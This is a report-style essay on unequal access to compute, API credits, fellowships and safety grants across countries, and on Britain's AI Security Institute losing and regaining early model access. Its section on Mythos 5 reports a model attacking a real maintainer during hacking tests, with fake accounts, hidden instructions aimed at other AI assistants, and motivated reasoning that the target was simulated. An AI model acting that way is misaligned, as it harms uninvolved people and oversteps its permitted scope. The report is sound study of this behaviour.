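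The open access call offered larger projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours each, from a total budget of 8 million. Applicants had to review up to five rival proposals and were disqualified if they missed the review deadline. The call closed on July 17, 2026, and the first projects could start on August 24. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* also describes a middle route, which offers small and medium-sized British companies up to 20,000 GPU-hours.

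Both countries' programmes exclude independent researchers, who are fairly common in AI safety, even if they live in an eligible country. Both require an organisation's email address, and British project leads also need a contract that outlasts the project.

Small non-profits may also have to contribute money. When a non-academic organisation does applied research through Gateway, the compute can account for at most 70% of the project's eligible costs. If the compute is worth $14,400, the organisation must show total costs of at least $20,571 and cover the other $6,171 itself. This is easier for a group that already pays its staff than for one with no money.

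### What one machine can do in a month

A useful unit of research is one standard AI server, with eight GPUs, running for 30 days. That takes 8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 GPU-hours, which cost $14,400 at an assumed commercial price of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, or weight, for every token of text. An H100 GPU can sustain perhaps 400 trillion operations a second in training. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 8 billion × 10 million operations, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. Real experiments also spend a lot of time on loading, testing and mistakes, but even if each run took ten times as long, the month would cover about 1,700 of them.

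That is plenty for a serious study of whether harmful training examples remove a model's safety behaviour. The researcher could vary the number of examples, repeat each condition with different random starting points, and compare several models. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the same pessimistic estimate gives about 200 runs. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, and eight 80-gigabyte GPUs have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Researchers usually fine-tune a model of this size by training a small set of added weights and keeping the original ones fixed, because updating all the weights would need more memory than the machine has.

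Interpretability work often needs even less computing time. Running a billion tokens through the 8-billion-parameter model to record its activations would take about 11 GPU-hours at full speed, or 110 with the same allowance for waste. The rest of the month could go to sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break activations into parts a person can understand, and to experiments that switch those parts on and off, though storage might run out before GPU time does.

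The example budget runs short when researchers train new models. OpenRSI, a project that turns published model-development work into tests for AI research agents, lists the GPU-hours per run for three research-scale examples. An image generator takes 5,815, just over the month's allowance. A series of small language models, the largest with about 2.5 billion parameters, takes 18,432, and further training of a 122-billion-parameter model takes 20,864. None of these is near the frontier. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for its V3 model of December 2024, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. That is 484 times the example monthly allowance and about twice the largest award in Britain's open access call. V3 has 671 billion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter it would not fit in the example machine's memory.

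Compute worth $14,400 is enough for much of the published safety research on small and medium-sized open-weight models, but not for studying how dangerous behaviour emerges as a large model trains. It also gives no access to the internals of closed models.

The price a researcher pays for the experiment depends on their country. An academic in Britain or the United States whose application succeeds pays nothing. One in India would pay about ₹374,000 ($4,300) at the average subsidised rate. The standard fellowship for a new Indian doctoral student has been ₹37,000 a month since 2023, so the subsidised price equals ten months of a student's income. A researcher in a country with no programme pays the full $14,400.

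### Academics in rich countries are short of compute too

In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their hardware. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with it at three out of five or lower, though the sample was small and dissatisfied researchers may have been more likely to respond. Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long it would take to train well-known models on typical academic hardware. The developers of Pythia-1B, a small open language model, had used 64 GPUs for three days. With better settings, four GPUs could train it in 18 days, or 1,728 GPU-hours. The example budget of 5,760 GPU-hours would cover three such runs.

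In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues studied publications rather than questioning academics. They found that purely academic teams had become rarer in compute-intensive research, especially on large general-purpose models, and that academics were turning to industry's pre-trained models. They worried that this would leave influential models with less independent scrutiny, and recommended public compute with priority for interpretability, safety and security. NAIRR's first call came close to that recommendation, but later calls moved away from it.

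Both works describe a period before most of the current public machines were running. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises three newer reviews that the British government commissioned, two of which asked users about their compute. The consultancy London Economics found that 43 universities had run 414 projects on AIRR, and that around two-fifths of all users credited it with new products, services or other innovations. Technopolis, another consultancy, found that national facilities supply just under a third of the compute that academics use. That share is probably too high, because the survey reached users of those facilities more easily than non-users.

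Technopolis' estimate of total demand is harder to believe. It puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, enough to keep around four million H100s running continuously, which is more than twice OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. National programmes supposedly meet 15% of this demand, or at least 5 billion hours, but Isambard-AI can supply only about 48 million hours a year even if every GPU runs without a break. The 15% may describe respondents' usage patterns rather than GPU-hours. Either way, the forecast that demand will reach 1.1 trillion hours by 2031 deserves little weight.

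London Economics found that Britain's AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period it studied, even though the programme offered powerful GPUs for free. Some researchers who could have benefited presumably didn't know about it, lacked the skills or had no funding for their time, since AIRR does not pay salaries. The finding is some of the best evidence that compute is not always the main constraint, at least in a country with strong universities. It may already be out of date, because the evaluation also found signs that demand was starting to strain capacity as the government gave start-ups computing time.

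Outside researchers can lose access to shared computers when funding runs short. Eight universities in northern England shared a machine called Bede until its funding ended in July 2026, and six of them agreed to keep it running for another year. Outside users lost their allocation, and Manchester's share rose from an eighth to a sixth. According to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026), the newer GPUs have more users than they can handle, while the older ones are partly idle. The United States has a similar problem on a larger scale. According to the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, the number of researchers who need shared computing and the price of hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

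### How much of the gap is between countries

If Ghana bought a copy of Isambard-AI, the larger part of Britain's public computing programme, it would still have only about one GPU for every 320 that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. In number of GPUs, nearly all of the gap is therefore between the leading companies and everyone else, including academics in both Bristol and Accra. Anthropic's safety work alone, at roughly six million GPU-hours a week, would use up all the GPU-hours in Britain's open access call in about nine days.

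The number of GPU-hours is a poor guide to what researchers can do, because the first few thousand make experiments possible and the next few thousand matter less. Access to those first hours depends heavily on the country a researcher works in. A British academic can get 10,000 hours free within about a month. In a country without a programme, the same hours cost $25,000 at $2.50 each, and the researcher's university may never have paid for cloud computing before. The gap between companies and universities determines whether anyone outside the companies can study frontier-scale training. But a large body of work needs only a machine or two, and who can take part in it depends on the differences between countries.

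Closing the second gap would take far fewer resources. One per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity is about 480,000 GPU-hours, enough for 83 projects of 5,760 hours each. Britain could offer that share to safety researchers abroad with little effect on the machine's other users.

Governments have reasons not to open their supercomputers to the whole world. Taxpayers expect the benefits at home, and AIRR's rules require projects to aim at benefits within Britain. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) offers a more principled defence. It treats NAIRR and EuroHPC as pooled public resources and draws on Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that the arrangements that lasted had clear rules about who could use the resource and required users to contribute to its upkeep.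 A supercomputer open to the whole world, with no contribution from most of it, would meet neither condition.

The argument for reserving public computing for a country's own researchers is weaker for safety research than for most other uses. If a team in Nairobi finds a flaw in a model that people in Britain use, British users benefit as soon as the team publishes. A small quota for foreign researchers, with clear rules, would also meet Ostrom's first condition, that a shared resource has clear boundaries, because those boundaries do not have to follow national borders. Her condition about contributions is harder to meet, although foreign researchers could contribute work such as tests in languages that few British researchers speak.

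Countries could also pool their money. Speakers at a Duke University event that Connerly describes argued that a group of countries could reach a scale that none could afford alone, and would keep more control than if they rented from a large foreign cloud company. The members would have to agree on contributions, priorities and what happens when demand exceeds supply. Without such rules, the largest contributor could decide everything, and the smaller members would again depend on someone else's consent. Limits on chip exports could also restrict which members might host the hardware. EuroHPC shows that countries can settle such questions, but it had the EU's budget and legal system, and a group of African or Latin American countries would have to start with much less.

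## Company credits, fellowships and safety grants

AI developers and charitable foundations aren't accountable to one country's taxpayers, so they could support safety researchers almost anywhere. In practice, small awards are open to researchers in more countries than large ones. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credit to researchers in nearly every country. Anthropic's fellowship, worth about $125,000 per person, requires fellows to live in the United States, Britain or Canada.

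### API credits and where researchers can use them

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers credit to use any of the company's publicly available models. The credit expires after 12 months. OpenAI particularly encourages applicants with little money, and its suggested subjects include alignment, misuse and robustness. It also suggests interpretability, although an API does not show a model's internals.

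OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires applicants to have a current affiliation with a university, research organisation or research non-profit, and rules out independent researchers. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and issues credit four to six weeks later. Someone who applies just after the June review could wait until early November. Researchers who move to another university can't take the credit with them, and those who need more have to apply again.

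Recipients of the credit must follow the same usage policies as everyone else, even when they study misuse, and can appeal if OpenAI suspends their account. A user on the free tier must register a payment method to qualify for higher rate limits (caps on how fast a program can send requests), even though the credit covers the bill. OpenAI blocks anyone who uses a payment method from a country it does not support, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. An Iranian doctoral student in Istanbul with only an Iranian bank card could lose access despite living in a supported country.

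In mid-2026, OpenAI supported its API in all 193 UN member states except Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Hong Kong was also unsupported, and Ukraine was supported "with certain exceptions". All 54 African member states were supported, so a university researcher in Malawi has the same right to apply as one in the United States.

Researchers working in China cannot officially use OpenAI's API to test its models. For safety research, this is the most important gap in the API's availability, because only the United States has more safety articles in ETO's count.

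Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program also gives free API credit for safety and alignment work, typically $1,000 in mid-2025. The company offers more to researchers in other sciences, with up to $20,000 a month in credit through its AI for Science programme, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*. Applicants to that programme must pass a biosecurity review, and people from countries including China, Russia and Iran are excluded. The External Researcher Access Program probably has similar exclusions, since its credit is for the same API.

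### What $1,000 buys in an agent evaluation

Suppose a researcher wants to test an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) on 200 tasks. An agent's behavior can vary between runs, so the researcher runs each task 10 times. At an assumed $5 a run, the evaluation costs 200 × 10 × $5 = $10,000. A $1,000 credit pays for 200 runs, enough to run all 200 tasks once each or 20 tasks 10 times each.

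The table compares these designs for an agent that succeeds half the time, on the assumption that half the variance in its results comes from differences in task difficulty and half from luck within each task. For n tasks with k runs each, the 95% margin of error for the agent's success rate on tasks of this kind is 1.96 × √(0.125/n + 0.125/(nk)).

| Design | Cost | Margin of error | Chance of seeing a 1-in-500 behaviour at least once |
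|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 10 runs each | $10,000 | ±5 percentage points | 98% |
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | $1,000 | ±7 percentage points | 33% |
| 20 tasks, 10 runs each | $1,000 | ±16 percentage points | 33% |

The small budget is enough to estimate the agent's average score surprisingly well if the researcher runs every task once. Spending ten times as much only narrows the margin of error from 7 points to 5, because the researcher learns nothing about other tasks by repeating the same ones.

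The small budget is much worse for comparing two models, because the credit has to cover both. If the same tasks are hard for both models, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points with $1,000 and 3 points with $10,000. A researcher with $1,000 could miss that a new version is noticeably worse than the old one.

Rare behaviour is the bigger problem for safety research. If an agent deletes the record of its actions once in every 500 runs, a test of 200 runs has about a two-in-three chance of missing it. If a behaviour never appears in a test, 200 runs can rule out only rates above about 1.5%, while 2,000 runs can rule out rates above about 0.15%. The smaller test could therefore miss a rate of 1%, at which an agent handling a million tasks a day would misbehave 10,000 times a day.

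How far the credit goes depends on the assumed price. At 50 cents a run, it would cover the whole evaluation, and at $50 it would buy 20 runs. At $5, the researcher would need ten successful applications to OpenAI to fund the full evaluation. At one per quarterly review, that would take more than two years, and OpenAI would probably have replaced the model by then.

### Fellowships

Under Anthropic's terms for the May and July 2026 cohorts of its Fellows Program, fellows get about $15,000 a month for compute and other research expenses. Over four months this comes to about $60,000, which is 60 times the OpenAI credit and enough to run the example evaluation six times. Fellows also get a mentor at the company and a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States, £2,310 in Britain or C$4,300 in Canada. The American stipend totals a little more than $65,000, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship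 Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026).

Fellows must already have the right to work full-time in one of those three countries and must be there during the programme. Anthropic does not sponsor visas. Fellows can work remotely within those countries or from shared offices in Berkeley and London.

The programme began in December 2024 with plans for 10 to 15 fellows. More than 200 people had taken part by the time Anthropic advertised the January 2027 cohort. Over 65% had published work from their fellowship, and over 35% had joined the company full-time. At the current rate, compute for 200 fellows would cost about $12 million, the same as 12,000 credits of $1,000 each. Some of that would fund work other than safety research, since Rumage lists machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning and economics among the programme's newer tracks.

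OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship in April, a pilot running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. It includes a monthly stipend, compute support and mentoring. Fellows can use a workspace in Berkeley or work remotely. The announcement does not require remote fellows to live in particular countries, but it leaves the detailed eligibility rules to the application form. Scholars World, a Nigerian website that advertises scholarships, listed visa support, $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for compute. OpenAI's announcement does not mention visas or give any amounts. If the listing is right, the fellowship offers about as much as Anthropic's and is easier for foreigners to join.

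Neither fellowship gives researchers much more model access than paying customers have. OpenAI's fellows get API credits but cannot use its internal systems, and Anthropic's mainly use public APIs and open-weight models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* notes that fellows usually have no direct authority over product releases, and that OpenAI did not explain how their findings would affect its decisions.

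Anthropic's fellows also have less freedom to choose their subject than ordinary grant recipients. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. This is a good way to learn research, and it has produced well-known work, including a study in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail in simulated offices. But a $60,000 grant without a mentor would be better for someone who wants to investigate a problem that no Anthropic researcher has thought of.

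### Sanctions, misuse, visas and mentoring

Sanctions explain some of the gaps in OpenAI's list of countries, because American companies cannot deal freely with Cuba, Iran or North Korea. They do not fully explain the absence of China, which is under no general American embargo, or of Syria, which was still missing about a year after the United States ended its main sanctions programme there. Anthropic's fellows cannot live in Ireland, Japan or Ghana, and sanctions do not explain that restriction.

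The danger of misuse is a good reason to restrict models without safeguards, but it is a poor reason to keep research credits small, because the credits pay for a service that anyone in a supported country can buy. Fraud is a more serious concern, since people might invent a research project and use the credits for something else. OpenAI checks that applicants and their institutions are genuine, and developers could reduce the risk by vetting people more carefully before giving them larger amounts. Anthropic already does something similar with its biosecurity review for AI for Science.

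Visas are an obstacle for a short programme because getting one can take longer than the fellowship's four months. Anthropic sponsors visas for permanent staff but warns that it cannot get one for every candidate. Constellation, the research centre that handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship and runs its Berkeley workspace, has a separate programme that brings researchers to Berkeley for three to six months. It is open to people from anywhere in the world, according to the job-board listing *Visiting Fellow*. The listing offers travel, housing and meals but mentions no salary, which may make immigration simpler.

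Fellows who stay at home would not need a visa, and mentoring is no reason to prevent this. A mentor can supervise only a few people, which limits the number of fellows but not where they live. Anthropic already accepts remote fellows in Vancouver and London, which are eight hours apart, and Accra is in the same time zone as London in winter.

Payroll is a better reason, because a company that pays a weekly stipend and provides benefits has to follow tax and employment law in every country where fellows live. It could avoid much of that work by giving the grant to the fellow's university instead, but then it would have to check the university.

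Recruitment is probably the best explanation for the location rule. Anthropic looks for fellows interested in a full-time job at the company, and more than a third of fellows have taken one. An employer has good reason to choose people who can already work in the countries where it hires, but a fellowship run this way does little for research in other countries.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, supports researchers of any nationality through their institutions. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and several foundations. Grants range from £50,000 to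 £1 million. At the launch, DIGIT reported that the project would also offer up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the full amount would buy two to three million hours.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If those 60 shared the full amount, the average grant was about £450,000. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

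Chance could account for much of the drop from 42 countries to eight, although it looks like bias towards rich countries. Only 7.5% of applications succeeded. If every application had been equally likely to succeed, a country with five applications would have had a 68% chance of winning nothing. Many of the 42 countries may have had fewer than five.

Most of the awards that the institute and universities have publicised went to American teams. The institute chose three projects to illustrate the range of its grants: one led by teams at Yale and MIT, one led by Stanford, and one from LawZero, a Canadian non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects led by Stanford researchers. Universities publicise their own successes, so these five projects are weak evidence about the other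 55. Even so, the British government is using its fund to pay for work at some of the world's richest universities, including some with access to NAIRR.

The project's seven advisers are also mostly in North America. Five work at American universities or research organisations, one is in Montreal and one is at Google DeepMind, according to the UK AI Security Institute. None works at an institution in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

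Some rules make it harder for small or new groups to apply, wherever they are. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract for the whole project, so most doctoral students cannot lead a project. The institute checks each organisation's legal registration and finances. It usually pays monthly in arrears, after the organisation reports its progress.

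A group with a £200,000 grant for one year would spend about £16,700 a month before getting any of it back. A large university could easily cover this, but a non-profit in Nairobi with two employees might have to borrow the money. The institute can make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances. Offering this routinely to small organisations that pass the financial checks would help more.

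The funding is also hard to plan around. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round for that summer. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

### Philanthropic funding by country

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. The grant went to Resolution,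 a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute when the Alignment Project began.

Coefficient Giving does not break these totals down by country, but an older grant list gives some idea of where the money used to go. Open Philanthropy recommended $15.7 million for alignment projects on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Of the first ten researchers listed, eight worked at American universities or institutes and two at Canadian ones. The sample is small and several years old, but it is more concentrated in the United States than safety publishing, where American organisations contributed to 30% of the most-cited articles.

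The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading American developers, has also funded outside research. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees, including Apollo Research in London and the California Institute of Technology. The fund now seems to be winding down, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey by the charitable funding platform Manifund.

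Some of the funders in Manifund's survey restrict grants to particular countries, while others have no such limit.

| Funder | Amount | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | More than $1 billion expected in 2026 | Varies by call; staff find most grantees themselves |
| NVIDIA | Compute valued at $250 million over five years | Researchers in Britain |
| Astralis Foundation | About $100 million planned for 2026 | Mainly groups working on Asia, including China, or Europe; no open applications |
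| GTR AI Safety Fund | €50 million over three to seven years | People and new organisations in any country |
| Mercor AI Safety Fund | $5 million | Applicants in the United States or Britain |
| AI Forge (US government) | About $1.5 million per award | US universities |

Coefficient Giving's formal eligibility rules restrict access less than the way it finds people to fund. One of its calls for work on AI governance welcomed applicants from anywhere in the world, according to the listing *Request for Proposals*. But Manifund reports that most of Coefficient Giving's grants come from the funder's own research rather than from applications. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is now the main limit on its work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million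 for him to set up an institute. A winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, can easily get such a conversation, but an equally capable researcher at a little-known university may never meet anyone who makes grants.

Total funding for AI safety is therefore growing quickly, but it can remain scarce for people outside funders' networks. Hiring grant-makers in more countries would help, as would more open applications. The GTR AI Safety Fund accepts proposals of one to three pages at any time and aims to respond within 21 days. Manifund expects the fund to give about $10 million in 2026, roughly 1% of what Coefficient Giving plans to commit.

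Small grants can still make a large difference. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also funds individuals and new projects, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, an average of about $7,200. Its Rapid Grants go up to $20,000, and applicants wait an average of five days for a decision. A $20,000 grant would pay for a month's use of an eight-GPU server, at $14,400, and leave $5,600 for living expenses.

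## Britain's AI Security Institute and access that depends on consent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which leads the Alignment Project, is the best-resourced government evaluator outside the United States and China. It has public money, technical staff and enough computing power to run long tests on frontier models hundreds of times, but it has no legal right to access the models. In September 2026 it lost early access to new American models for reasons unrelated to money or computing power, so its case helps isolate the effect of losing model access.

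### A research body with voluntary access

Britain set up the institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first global AI safety summit, and renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in 2025. The institute has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its tests cover hacking, chemistry, biology and autonomy, which includes a model's ability to do AI research or copy itself onto other computers.

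The institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff can advise ministers and publish results, but they cannot order a developer to hand over a model. The leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

Bloomberg describes the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, though its exact budget is hard to separate from other spending. The latest British Budget allocated £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This is in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Most of the new money may go to cyber defence, but if even a tenth of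 the £500 million went to testing, that would be nearly twice the Alignment Project's £27 million.

The arrangement also gives developers expert testing and lets them cite a government body in their safety documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and of its monitorability, meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. In return, developers have given the institute more access than an ordinary API account offers, switching off safeguards for its tests and letting its researchers read models' full chains of thought.

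### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the institute published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. One test was a 32-step attack on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

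Ten attempts give only a rough idea of the success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. But the exact rate matters less for judging danger than the fact that the model succeeded at all, because an attacker can usually try again. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. The risk would be lower if defenders noticed the failed attempts and responded.

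Some reports attribute this result to Mythos 5, which did not come out until June 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 and the publicly released Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked a real person

In July 2026, during the institute's own hacking tests, several models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations that had no part in the tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer (the person in charge of the code) to accept the change, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions.

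The institute disclosed the incident, then investigated the model's behaviour and published the results in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access. During long tasks, the testing software regularly replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Then they either let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and break the rules.

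With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

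The researchers also looked at how Mythos 5 justified its belief that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use coding assistants have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found more of them in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. All of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

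They call this "motivated reasoning", and the motive was probably to finish the task. They argue that a lack of ability would not explain the pattern, because Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did. Another possible explanation for why the errors were all in the same direction is that a model that has met many simulated targets in training might assume that any target is simulated, whether or not this helps it finish the task. But that would not explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking when it could correctly answer that the target was real.

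To find out how common such attacks were, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. When GPT-5.5 held back, though, its reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles rather than harm or the rules, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

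The drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor may partly reflect the newer model's ability to recognise a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's later models considered this much more often. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated.

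Outsiders could not have done this study with an ordinary API account. The researchers needed to see the models' full reasoning and run them without the filters that normally block hacking. They also needed a large budget. A rate of 0.3% implies at least 286 runs of Mythos 5.1, and at $5 each, those alone would have exceeded a $1,000 research credit.

Even the institute's access had limits. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 too strongly for completing tasks, but they couldn't test this because they lacked information about its training that only Anthropic could provide.

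The institute also had an interest in the outcome, since its tests had let the models reach real people. A finding that the model was badly aligned could draw attention away from poor containment. But the study says that evaluators must prevent harm even when a model tries to cause it. Anthropic has published a separate analysis of the incident, and the institute is sharing the transcripts with METR, an American evaluation group, for an independent review. These are good safeguards against a self-serving account, though Anthropic also has an interest in how people understand the incident.

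### How early access stopped and resumed

In June, temporary US export restrictions cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). AI agents had broken into companies weeks before.

On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that Anthropic had given access to comparable American organisations. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

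At first it could have been one company's choice, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. The British government pointed to that test in its response, avoided criticising Anthropic and said the institute worked closely with the company.

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

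According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. When it announced Mythos 5.1, the company limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to give more partners, including foreign ones, access as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Developers could again give the institute early access without going against the administration's wishes, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, another sign that the administration was taking AI safety more seriously. The reversal allowed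 developers to share models with the institute but did not require them to.

| Model | Release in 2026 | The institute's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Published hacking results in April |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9 | Was testing it in July |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | None before release, according to the Financial Times; included in the alignment study |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Tested it before release |
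| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Reportedly none before release; included in the alignment study |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Published hacking results on December 1; start of access unclear |

The institute eventually got access to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, since both appear in the alignment study. The delay probably did little direct harm, because Anthropic had initially limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and the model attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 did in the institute's simulations. But the institute could not have known that on September 1.

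### What testers can change before a release

A tester who finds a flaw before release can get the developer to fix it before anyone exploits it. For example, OpenAI gave another outside group, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 22 days before the public release. SecureBio delivered its first findings four days after getting access.

SecureBio found that an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model had refused throughout with all the planned safeguards on, so the flaw was in a backup layer, which would have mattered if someone had found a way past the filters. SecureBio could have reported the flaw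 after the launch, but the weaker version might have been in use by then.

The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra too, on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range to date. The range simulates a company network that has been through a security review, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model solved the range in all 12 runs with its hacking safeguards off. With 12 successes in 12 runs, a true success rate below about 74% is unlikely. The model should be less capable of this for public users, who get it with safeguards on.

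AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on December 1, two weeks after the model's release. Its summary does not include the date the institute got access. The publication date does not show whether the institute had access before the release, because at about five hours a run, it could have done all the runs afterward. OpenAI was at least cooperating again by December 1, because testing without safeguards requires the developer's help.

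It is also unclear whether the institute had access to Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it on November 9. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model's system card includes a report on its capabilities from METR, an American group, but that is not evidence either way about the British institute. The Telegraph's report shows that Washington had stopped objecting to early access, but not that the institute got it.

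### One decision or a policy

When the Financial Times published its story, The Next Web suggested that withholding one model might be a single decision rather than a policy, and that the next launch would show which it was. That launch, Opus 5.5, made it look like a policy. A senior American official then told Politico that the government had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. Forty days after the release of Mythos 5.1, The Telegraph reported that the policy had been reversed.

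The official's claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both can be true only if American testers finished early enough for the institute to test the model before release too. Under a policy of testing in America first, British access would therefore depend on how long the American tests took and how long the developer was willing to wait.

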